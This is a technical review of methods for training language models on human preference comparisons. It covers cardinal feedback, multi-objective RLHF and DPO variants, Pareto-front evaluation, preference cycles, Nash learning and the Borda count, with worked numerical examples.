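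The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. Labellers compared the responses, stated payments and then said which model they preferred. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%, a difference of 28 cases. The two methods favoured different models in only 48 cases. Order alone was therefore usually enough to identify the preferred model, although payments clearly helped when it wasn't. Labellers may also have tried to choose a model consistent with the payments they had just stated.

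In a simulation, a reward model supplied exact reward differences to cardinal DPO and only the winners to ordinary DPO. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows what cardinal feedback could achieve with perfect amounts, but human payments are much noisier.

The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human payments:

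| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on important pairs and worse on style, as expected if it gives more weight to serious mistakes. But several accuracies are close to or below the 50% expected from guessing, and they depend heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO led on the first measure by 65% to 50%, but at $\beta = 0.25$ both methods scored 34%. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the gap there is about ten wins, or roughly 1.5 standard errors. Both models lost nearly all their comparisons with the GPT-4 baseline.

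The labels also have limits. Labellers stated amounts but did not pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were not very different, and if labellers exaggerated by the same factor for every pair, only the scale would change. But if they exaggerate more about safety than about style, the trade-off between the two changes. Only five people supplied the labels, and in a small check they agreed about 67% of the time. Some stated amounts in money, while others stated them relative to a reference improvement. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation makes the amounts comparable across people only if everyone's true preferences are equally spread out.

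A payment is also an overall judgement, so this dataset doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Developers could ask labellers for a payment on each objective, which would put both in the same unit and address the scale problem. But a labeller might pay little to avoid a response that endangers someone else.

### Perfect comparisons and limited models

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, examine how bad the outcome can be. They are interested in tasks such as research reports and trip planning, where a developer wants to train on the quality of the final result but only people can judge it. They assume the developer can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training.

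In their setting, a pretrained model has a fixed set of $m$ strategies for answering, and further training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompt. The model can't distinguish all prompts, so it must use the same strategy for many of them. If it could choose a strategy for each prompt separately, the order of the responses would be enough to identify the best one. But when many prompts share a strategy, the best choice depends on whether a large gain on one prompt outweighs small losses on others, which the order doesn't show.

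The following numbers illustrate an example from the paper. There are three prompts that the model can't tell apart, and three strategies:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

C is the best strategy because its total over the three prompts is the highest, at 2.7, although it doesn't rank first on any of them. RLHF would choose A, because A wins the most comparisons. If C were worth 0.1 on each prompt instead of 0.9, every comparison would come out the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the best strategy.

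The main theorem generalises this to any pretrained model and any method of training on comparisons. In every case, there is some measure of quality on which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$. The theorem assumes far more possible prompts than strategies or internal categories. It holds even if all annotators agree, so the loss doesn't depend on pooling the choices of people who disagree. But this is a worst-case result that doesn't show typical tasks are anywhere near as bad, and nobody knows how to count a real model's strategies.

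Zhao and colleagues also answer the argument that annotators' errors reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is proportional to its quality, so that a response worth 0.2 beats one worth 0.1 two-thirds of the time. A response worth 0.8 then beats one worth 0.4 equally often, although the improvement is four times as large. These choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with the logarithm of quality as the score. Comparisons can't show whether a score difference measures a difference in quality or a ratio, so this has to be assumed. If it measures a ratio, the worst-case factor grows in proportion to $m$ itself.

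Their practical example is backtracking, in which a model stops to check or correct its reasoning. For each of 50 questions, mostly mathematics and logic, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of pairs. A policy trained on such comparisons would learn to avoid backtracking, even though it helps on harder problems. The test left out cases in which backtracking corrects a wrong answer, where an annotator would probably prefer it. It also trained no policy, so it shows how the loss could arise but doesn't measure its size.

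The paper suggests two remedies. The first is to have annotators declare a tie unless one response is much better. In the table, C would then tie with the best strategy on every prompt, so it would never lose. This remedy suits tasks where an answer either succeeds or fails. The second is to add a few numerical judgements. A result from voting theory shows that the loss can be limited to a constant factor if each voter answers a number of such questions that grows only with $\log^2 m$. Each prompt is a voter in this analogy, so the total number of questions could still be large.

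### Response times and ranked differences

Response times could provide information about amounts without extra questions, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, an annotator's evidence drifts at a speed $v$, the difference in value between two responses, and noise pushes it back and forth. The annotator decides when the evidence reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$. The chance of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2bv)$, so choices alone again identify only a product. Two explanations for a 95% win rate predict very different times:

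| Difference in value | Boundary | Win rate | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.15 |

The times are an original calculation in the model's own units. The method can therefore distinguish an annotator's caution from the strength of their preference, but it can't distinguish a small difference in value from a larger one that is hard to perceive, because the model measures value relative to the noise in the evidence. If safety problems are harder to see than differences in helpfulness, part of the scale problem remains.

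Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the average preference of a varied population, assuming everyone has the same boundary. In simulations and on data about choices between earlier and later payments, their method did as well as one given the boundary in advance. Reading two long chatbot responses takes far more time than making such choices, and much of that time is unrelated to preference.

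An early test on language-model data was discouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used strength signals only to rank comparisons, for example within one annotator's work, so that slow and fast readers don't need a common scale. The reward model learns to give larger reward gaps to comparisons that rank higher. They tried three signals on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. Using agreement among the annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over plain Bradley-Terry. Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times did poorly. The researchers suspect that the many other questions annotators had to answer distorted the times.

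Agreement is a choice frequency, so it can't distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous advice either. But annotators could in principle supply the information missing from the two-prompt proof, without giving any numbers, by ranking the differences between responses. An annotator could say whether correcting the medical advice matters more than improving the letter, and the two imaginary developers would answer differently. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough rankings of differences determine the scores up to a choice of zero and unit. Their experiments inferred such rankings from other signals instead of asking annotators for them.

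## How is a policy trained on comparisons for several objectives?

To train a policy for several objectives, developers have to turn comparisons into numerical scores that they can trade off. They usually do this by fitting reward models before training the policy. Other methods compute the scores within the policy's loss, or train one policy per objective and combine the policies' predictions when responding to a user.

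### Weighted sums and limits

The most common approach is to fit one Bradley-Terry reward model per objective, choose the weights, and train the policy on the weighted sum of the rewards with PPO and a KL penalty. Each choice of weights gives one policy, so a developer who wants to offer ten trade-offs has to train ten policies.

Developers can also maximise some objectives and set a minimum for the others. Li and colleagues write this as

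$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r_j(x,y)\big] \ge 0 \text{ for every limited objective } j$$

Each $r_j$ is the score minus the required minimum. Safe RLHF, for example, maximises helpfulness and limits the output of its cost model.

Doubling all harmlessness scores changes a weighted sum, but it doesn't change whether the scores meet a limit set at zero. Such a limit therefore avoids the scale problem, but comparisons alone can't determine where zero should be.

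The limit applies to the average over all responses. In the wasp example, A scores 9 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and B scores 5 and 8. If harmlessness must average at least 4.5, a policy can give A 58% of the time and B the rest, for an average helpfulness of 7.3. This policy meets the limit, but most users get the answer that leaves out the dangers.

### How a multiplier enforces a limit

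The standard way to enforce a limit is to give it a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$, and to adjust this weight during training. With one limited objective, each round has three steps:

1. Train the policy on the main reward plus $\lambda$ times the limited score, with the usual KL penalty.
2. Sample responses from the policy and average their limited scores.
3. If the average is below zero, raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the shortfall. If it is above zero, lower $\lambda$, but never below zero.

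With a step size $a$, the third step is $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - a\,\mathbb{E}[r_j]\big)$.

Li and colleagues use an example with only two possible responses. A risky response has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and a cautious one has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. Average safety is therefore exactly zero when the policy picks the risky response 30% of the time. The reference policy also picks it 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The table shows what happens if the policy trains to completion in every round and the step size is 0.6 (original calculations):

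| Round | Multiplier | Chance of the risky response | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 100% | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 91% | −0.61 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1% | +0.29 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 18% | +0.12 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 47% | −0.17 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 10% | +0.20 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 55% | −0.25 |

The multiplier keeps overshooting, so in later rounds the policy alternates between picking the risky response about 54% of the time and about 6% of the time. The average is the correct 30%, but developers deploy the last policy, not the average of all rounds. With a step size of 0.2, the multiplier settles at 1 and the policy picks the risky response 30% of the time.

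### Optimistic updates

Training the policy to completion in every round takes a lot of compute, so methods such as Safe RLHF update it only a little before adjusting the multiplier. The policy and multiplier can then circle the solution without reaching it. Li and colleagues propose an optimistic primal-dual method, in which "primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multipliers. It first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then returns to the starting point and uses the predictions to take the real step, which dampens the circling. In the two-response example with small policy updates, the optimistic method converged but the ordinary one did not.

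They prove that the last policy converges, not just the average. An upper bound on its distance from the best policy, and on the multiplier's distance from its best value, shrinks by a constant factor in each round. The proof assumes suitable step sizes, bounded scores, a reference policy that gives every response some minimum probability, and at least one policy that meets every limit by some margin. It also treats the policy as a table that can hold any probabilities. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the best policy, at a distance that depends on the error in each update. "Best" means best according to the learned reward models, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good policy if those models are flawed.

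The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic method met the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety. The researchers chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the test doesn't show what the optimistic method adds to a well-tuned run. They also applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and trained the policy with ordinary PPO. They compared the methods at a single safety limit, so the results don't show a Pareto front.

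### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, avoid reinforcement learning with multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It needs comparisons for one objective, $k$, and scores for all the others. The derivation starts from the same relation between policy and reward as DPO, but the reward is now a weighted sum:

$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

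Solving for $r_k$ means subtracting the other objectives and dividing by $w_k$. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model for objective $k$ cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - m\right)\right], \qquad m = \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

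The margin $m$ has the same role as the offset of Amini and colleagues, but it comes from the other objectives rather than from the strength of the preference.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B on helpfulness 73% of the time, a gap of 1 in Bradley-Terry units, and a reward model scores A 2 points lower on harmlessness. The table shows the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference model, and the gap in implied total reward at which training stops:

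| | Weight on helpfulness 0.8 | Weight on helpfulness 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin when the annotator chose A | −0.5 | −2 |
| Push towards A from such a comparison | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Margin when the annotator chose B | +0.5 | +2 |
| Push towards B from such a comparison | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Average push over all comparisons | 0.14 towards A | 0.30 towards B |
| Final gap, A minus B | +0.4 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, the policy learns to favour B, although A wins most of the helpfulness comparisons in the training data. The final gaps are the weighted sums of the two differences, $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ and $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of A over B are 55 times as high as in the reference model with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 1/148 as high with equal weights.

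MODPO has the same solution as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, so it has the same scale problem. Its loss also divides by $w_k$, so if helpfulness has a weight of 0.1, the margin is nine times the harmlessness difference, and any error in that difference is also multiplied by nine.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. In one version of the test, they replaced the human labels with the judgements of two existing reward models, so they knew the true scores. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. MODPO did better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy trained with reinforcement learning can easily become harmless by refusing. MODPO also beat two simpler extensions of DPO, one that averaged the parameters of separately trained policies and one that added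 up weighted DPO losses.

The second task was answering questions from Wikipedia passages. Its margins came from models trained on annotators' labels for irrelevant, false or missing information, combined with overall comparisons. MODPO again had the better front. Training one policy with MODPO took 4.0 GPU-hours on the safety task and 9.4 on question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for reinforcement learning. A developer still has to train a new policy for each choice of weights.

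### Adding up losses instead of rewards

If every objective has its own comparisons, developers can train a policy without reward models. The simplest method calculates one DPO loss per objective and minimises their weighted sum. This can produce a different policy from maximising a weighted sum of rewards.

If response A wins 73% of comparisons on helpfulness but response B wins 99.8% on harmlessness, the reward gaps are about 1 and 6. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum of rewards favours B by 0.4 points. The weighted loss averages the win rates instead, which gives A a win rate of about 59% and a lead of 0.34 points (an original calculation). Because a win rate can't exceed 100%, a very large difference in harmlessness counts for little more than a clear one. This limits the damage from badly scaled scores, but it also hides serious harm.

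Training on a weighted sum of losses can also stall progress on one objective. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in the policy's parameters in which that loss rises fastest, and training lowers the loss by moving the opposite way. When the gradients conflict, a step that lowers the weighted sum may raise one of the losses. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RACO, which adapts conflict-averse gradient descent, an earlier technique for training one model on several tasks.

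In each step, RACO first computes the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. It then looks for a mixture of the individual gradients, with shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, that would most help the objective that improves least. Used directly, this mixture can give too much influence to an objective that the user considers minor. RACO therefore cuts each share down to the user's weight if it is larger, and adds the result to the original gradient:

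$$G = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde g}{\lVert \tilde g\rVert}, \qquad \tilde g = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. In an example from the paper, two objectives have opposite labels on two prompts, and their weights are 0.05 and 0.95. The original technique gives the minor objective a share of 0.69, which RACO cuts to 0.05. These are the losses after 100 steps:

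| Method | Loss on the minor objective | Loss on the major objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain weighted loss | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without the cut | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Performance on the minor objective falls during training with RACO, but less than it does with the plain weighted loss.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which RACO converges is a stationary point of the weighted loss and is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change to the parameters would lower all the losses at once. Pareto-criticality is a weaker condition than lying on the Pareto front, and the proof assumes gradients computed on all the data, not on the small batches used in practice. Plain training on the weighted loss also leads to points with both properties, so RACO's advantage must come from the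 path it takes to them. The path can matter because developers usually stop training before it has converged. For two objectives, Chen and colleagues also prove that cutting the shares gives a larger guaranteed improvement in the weighted loss per step than the original technique does.

One experiment compared RACO with the plain weighted loss and with AMoPO, another method without reward models. Each method trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. Annotators supplied the quality comparisons, while the shorter summary always counted as more concise. The two objectives disagreed on 60% of the 92,858 pairs. RACO had the best Pareto front for both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that also improved Llama's conciseness.

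On BeaverTails, RACO generally had a better front than the two baselines with Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons in each of the eight match-ups. With equal weights, it won fewer than half in three of the eight. The percentages are consistent with 166 comparisons per match-up, which would give a standard error of about 4 points, so several of these results could be ties. The researchers tuned $c$ for each family of models.

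### Limits without multipliers chosen by hand

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes MOPO, an algorithm that uses preference data to maximise a primary objective while keeping the others above thresholds the developer can adjust. MOPO alternates between closed-form updates. Agnihotri chooses the thresholds based on the expected returns of existing policies on the other objectives. If the thresholds are high enough relative to these returns, the solution is on the Pareto front.

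When an objective is known only through comparisons, a win rate is the most natural unit for a threshold. For example, a developer could require the policy's answers to beat the reference model's on harmlessness at least 60% of the time. Such a limit needs no zero point or common scale, but its meaning depends on the reference model, because a policy that beats a dangerous model 60% of the time can still be unsafe.

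Agnihotri tested MOPO on phi-1.5, a small language model, using assistant conversations and Reddit summaries. Varying the harmlessness threshold traced a Pareto front. The results are reported as normalised rewards, a scale that the win-rate example would not use.

### Combining policies at decoding time

Developers can also postpone the choice of weights until the policies are finished. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, train one policy per objective and combine their predictions while writing a response. If each policy $\pi_i$ is the best one for its reward $r_i$, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, then $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. With weights that add up to 1, multiplying the policies gives

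$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

which is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. Checking every possible response would take too long, so the method picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{s}\; \prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Suppose the helpfulness policy gives "Spray" a probability of 0.6 and "Call" 0.2 as the first word of the wasp answer, and the harmlessness policy gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the products are 0.35 for "Spray" and 0.29 for "Call", so the answer begins with "Spray". With equal weights they are 0.24 and 0.37, and it begins with "Call".

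The policies can come from DPO, so the method needs no reward models. But the hidden scale of each objective still affects the result. If one policy was trained with half the $\beta$ of the other, its objective counts twice as much as its assigned weight. The system also has to run all the policies at once, and they must use the same tokenizer.

Shi and colleagues bound the shortfall caused by imperfect policies. If the log-probability of every response is within $L$ of its ideal value, the shortfall is at most $2e^{C}L$, where $C$ limits how far the policies lie from the reference model in KL divergence. At $C = 3$ this is about $40L$, so the bound is weak for policies that have moved far from the reference. It also doesn't cover the error from choosing one token at a time.

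The main baseline was rewarded soups, which average the parameters of the separate policies. Shi and colleagues prove that such an average can miss the best policy. They trained Llama-2-7B policies with PPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. For every pair of objectives, combining the policies' predictions gave a better Pareto front than averaging their parameters. With equal weights on all three objectives, it gave a 12.8% higher overall reward. Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum did better than combining predictions for harmlessness and humour, but took more compute. On BeaverTails, with policies trained by DPO, MODPO also did slightly better.

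The method can combine models that differ in size and training. One mixture of a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter chat models scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. The mixture scored 44 on school mathematics, compared with 33 for the coding model and 49.5 for one of the chat models.

Weights can be negative. When the researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 2 and harmlessness a weight of −1, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −12.0. Anyone who can set negative weights can therefore use a harmlessness policy to make the combined system more harmful.

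### One policy for all weights

Running several models for every response takes a lot of compute, and so does training a new policy for every user. A weight-conditioned policy avoids both because it takes the desired trade-off as part of its input. Developers vary the weights in the prompt during training, and the policy learns to answer accordingly. Shi and colleagues discuss several methods of this kind, including Rewards-in-Context and Controllable Preference Optimization, both from 2024. These methods require training only one policy, but they also need reward models, and the policy isn't guaranteed to respond correctly to weights that weren't in its training data.

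If the policy's prompt gives weights for the objectives, the reward vector must capture how responses differ on each objective, in units that developers can add together. If the prompt gives target scores, such as 8 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, a score must also mean the same thing on every prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the absolute level of their scores, so target scores work better with ratings than with comparisons.

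### How researchers compare Pareto fronts

Researchers draw a front by training or running a policy at several weightings of the objectives, scoring its responses on each objective and connecting the points that no other point beats on both. One method is clearly better than another if its front lies outside the other's everywhere. When the fronts cross, researchers can compare the areas under them, but the result depends on the reference point from which they measure the area.

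Suppose one method produces three policies with scores of (8, 3), (6, 6) and (3, 8), and another produces a single policy with (7, 7). The areas dominated by these scores are 48 and 49 when measured from (0, 0), but 153 and 144 when measured from (−5, −5), so the choice of reference point changes which method ranks higher. Since a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, these areas need a reference point that is meaningful independently of that zero.

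Selecting points after seeing the results can also make a front look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues evaluated their policies every tenth of an epoch (a full pass through the training data) and left out results that weren't on any front, so some of the remaining points may be there because of lucky measurements. They also plotted each reward against KL divergence from the reference model, which shows whether a method got higher scores by moving further from that model.

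The most important question is who supplies the scores. None of the fronts below rests on human evaluations of the final responses:

| Test | Source of the training signal | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO, safety with simulated labels | Comparisons by two reward models | The same two reward models |
| MODPO, safety with human labels | Human comparisons | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| MODPO, question answering | Human comparisons and error labels | Reward models trained on the same data |
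| RACO, quality and conciseness | Human comparisons and a length rule | Probabilities of held-out summaries |
| RACO, safety | Human comparisons | Safe RLHF's reward and cost models |
| Decoding, helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | Off-the-shelf reward models | Reward models for the same qualities |

Reusing the reward models for evaluation is reasonable in the test with simulated labels because their scores define the ground truth. In the question-answering test, a policy could gain by exploiting the evaluator's errors. This should favour reinforcement learning, which trains directly on the evaluator's scores, so it probably doesn't explain why MODPO did better. Zhou and colleagues left best-of-N sampling out of this comparison because it would have used the same models to select responses and to grade them.

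RACO's measure for summaries has a different weakness. It only checks whether the policy gives a higher probability to the preferred of two existing summaries, so it doesn't measure the quality of the summaries the policy writes. Longer texts also tend to have lower probabilities, which makes it easier to score well on conciseness.

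## What happens when people or objectives disagree about the order?

Most methods for training a policy on several objectives add up scores, although comparisons don't determine the scale of those scores. A developer who distrusts the scale could use only the order on each objective and let the objectives vote. Suppose three objectives rank three responses as follows:

| Objective | First | Second | Third |
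|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Harmlessness | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Two of the three objectives favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. No single score can represent it, because a score that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If developers pool equal numbers of comparisons from the three objectives, each response wins half of its comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. However much data it is trained on, the reward model then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one response in each pair wins 67% of the time.

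The cycle comes from combining rankings without the sizes of the differences between the ranked items. A weighted sum of numerical scores can't produce a cycle. Three annotators with these rankings would produce the same cycle, even though each is consistent.

### Predicting the preference for a pair

A model that reads both responses together and predicts which one wins can represent a cycle. But ranking 100 responses this way takes 4,950 predictions, and the result can depend on which response comes first in the input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which reads each response only once. It gives a response a vector $v$ instead of a score. With two numbers per vector, the log-odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ are

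$$s(y_1 \succ y_2) = v_{1,1}\,v_{2,2} - v_{1,2}\,v_{2,1}$$

If the vectors are drawn as arrows from a common point, each response beats those whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart in anticlockwise order, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of 67% when the arrows have length 0.89. If the second number in every vector is 1, the formula reduces to the difference between the first numbers, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

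With longer vectors, the model adds up several such terms, weighted according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length $2k$ can represent any pattern of preferences among $k$ responses. On test sets they built around cycles, their model was almost always right, while a Bradley-Terry model did about as well as guessing. Any model that gives each response a single score must do badly on such a test, because it can order at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle correctly. Zhang and colleagues' model also beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, but cycles can't explain that result because RewardBench has only two responses per prompt.

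Vectors can have trouble with a response that is simply better than the rest. With two numbers per vector, a response that beats A, B and C would need all three within half a turn of it, but they surround the whole circle. Longer vectors solve this case. However, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed length there is some cycle that leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. They therefore add a Bradley-Terry score to the vector term:

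$$s(y_1 \succ y_2) = r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \text{vector term}$$

A response with a high enough $r$ now wins regardless of the vector term. This hybrid scored higher than both older models on RewardBench 2, for example by 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. That benchmark also tests only whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones, so the gain doesn't measure how well the hybrid handles cycles.

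### Nash learning from human feedback

A model that predicts preferences for pairs doesn't supply a reward to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats training as a game between two policies instead. Each policy tries to produce the response that people prefer, and training looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

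$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the three-way cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to C two-thirds of the time. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a single prompt this solution is the maximal lottery, an established voting rule. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it.

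Nash learning can favour a different response from a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time (the probabilities are original calculations):

| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Bradley-Terry rank | Probability under Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1 | 17% |
| B | 35% | 3 | 17% |
| C | 50% | 2 | 67% |

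A has the best average because it beats B easily, but an opponent can choose C, which beats A. C is the safest choice because only B beats it, and an opponent who relies on B risks a heavy loss to A.

A language model has too many possible responses to solve the game exactly, so developers approximate the solution by self-play, in which the policy competes against earlier versions of itself. They usually add a KL penalty for both players, which gives the game a unique solution.

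### The Blackwell winner

Nash learning would count each of the three objectives as an equal vote. Bhatia and colleagues (2020) keep the objectives separate. The developer specifies a target, such as a minimum win rate on each objective, and the Blackwell winner is the mixture of responses that comes closest to the target against its worst-case opponent.

In the wasp example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time on helpfulness and B beats A 90% of the time on harmlessness. The table shows the lowest win rate on each objective that an opponent could force (original calculations):

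| Chance of giving A | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 0% | 10% | 50% |

If the developer averaged the two objectives first, A and B would tie, and Nash learning would accept any mixture of them. A target win rate of 30% on both objectives selects the equal mixture, while targets of 40% on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness select the mixture that gives A 75% of the time. With win rates, the objectives don't need a common scale, but the developer has to choose the targets.

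### How common are cycles?

Huang and colleagues write that human preferences often form cycles and cite research going back to a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. The cyclic test sets for their model and the General Preference Model were built to contain cycles, so they don't measure how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

Many datasets can't show whether people's preferences contain a cycle. A cycle needs at least three responses, and HelpSteer2, for example, has only two per prompt. Ranking datasets have more, but one annotator's ranking can't contain a cycle, so researchers would have to look for cycles in the pooled rankings of several people.

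Noise can also produce false cycles. If three responses are equally good and annotators compare each pair once, a cycle will appear by chance 25% of the time. Researchers therefore need repeated comparisons of every pair to tell real cycles from noise. Three objectives that ranked three responses independently at random would produce a majority cycle 5.6% of the time, which is a rough guide to how often real cycles might occur. (Both figures are original calculations.) Objectives that tend to agree would produce fewer cycles, while more responses would create more opportunities for one.

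### When users gain different amounts

Pooling people's choices can cause trouble even with two responses, where no cycle is possible. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 point from getting A instead of B, and 40 people each gain 5 points from getting B instead of A. B is better on average, since its supporters gain 200 points in total and A's supporters gain 60. The result of a vote depends on how noisy people's choices are:

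| How people choose | Share of choices for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Always the response they prefer | 60% | A |
| Bradley-Terry, gains of 1 and 5 | 44% | B |
| Bradley-Terry, gains of 5 and 25 | 60% | A |

In the second row, A's supporters choose A only 73% of the time because they gain little from it, while B's supporters choose B more than 99% of the time. Noise thus gives strong preferences more influence. Multiplying all gains by five leaves B just as far ahead in relative terms, but nearly everyone then chooses without error and the majority wins again. The switch happens at about 1.6 times the original gains.

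This problem comes from combining different people's choices, whereas the impossibility theorem concerns a single developer's preferences. A reward model trained on the pooled choices can't distinguish a person who chose A by mistake from one who wanted A.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity or the objective the annotator had in mind. They show that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by a voting rule, the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its chance of beating a response drawn at random from those in the comparison data:

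$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The proof is short if the data are unlimited and every response can have any score. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

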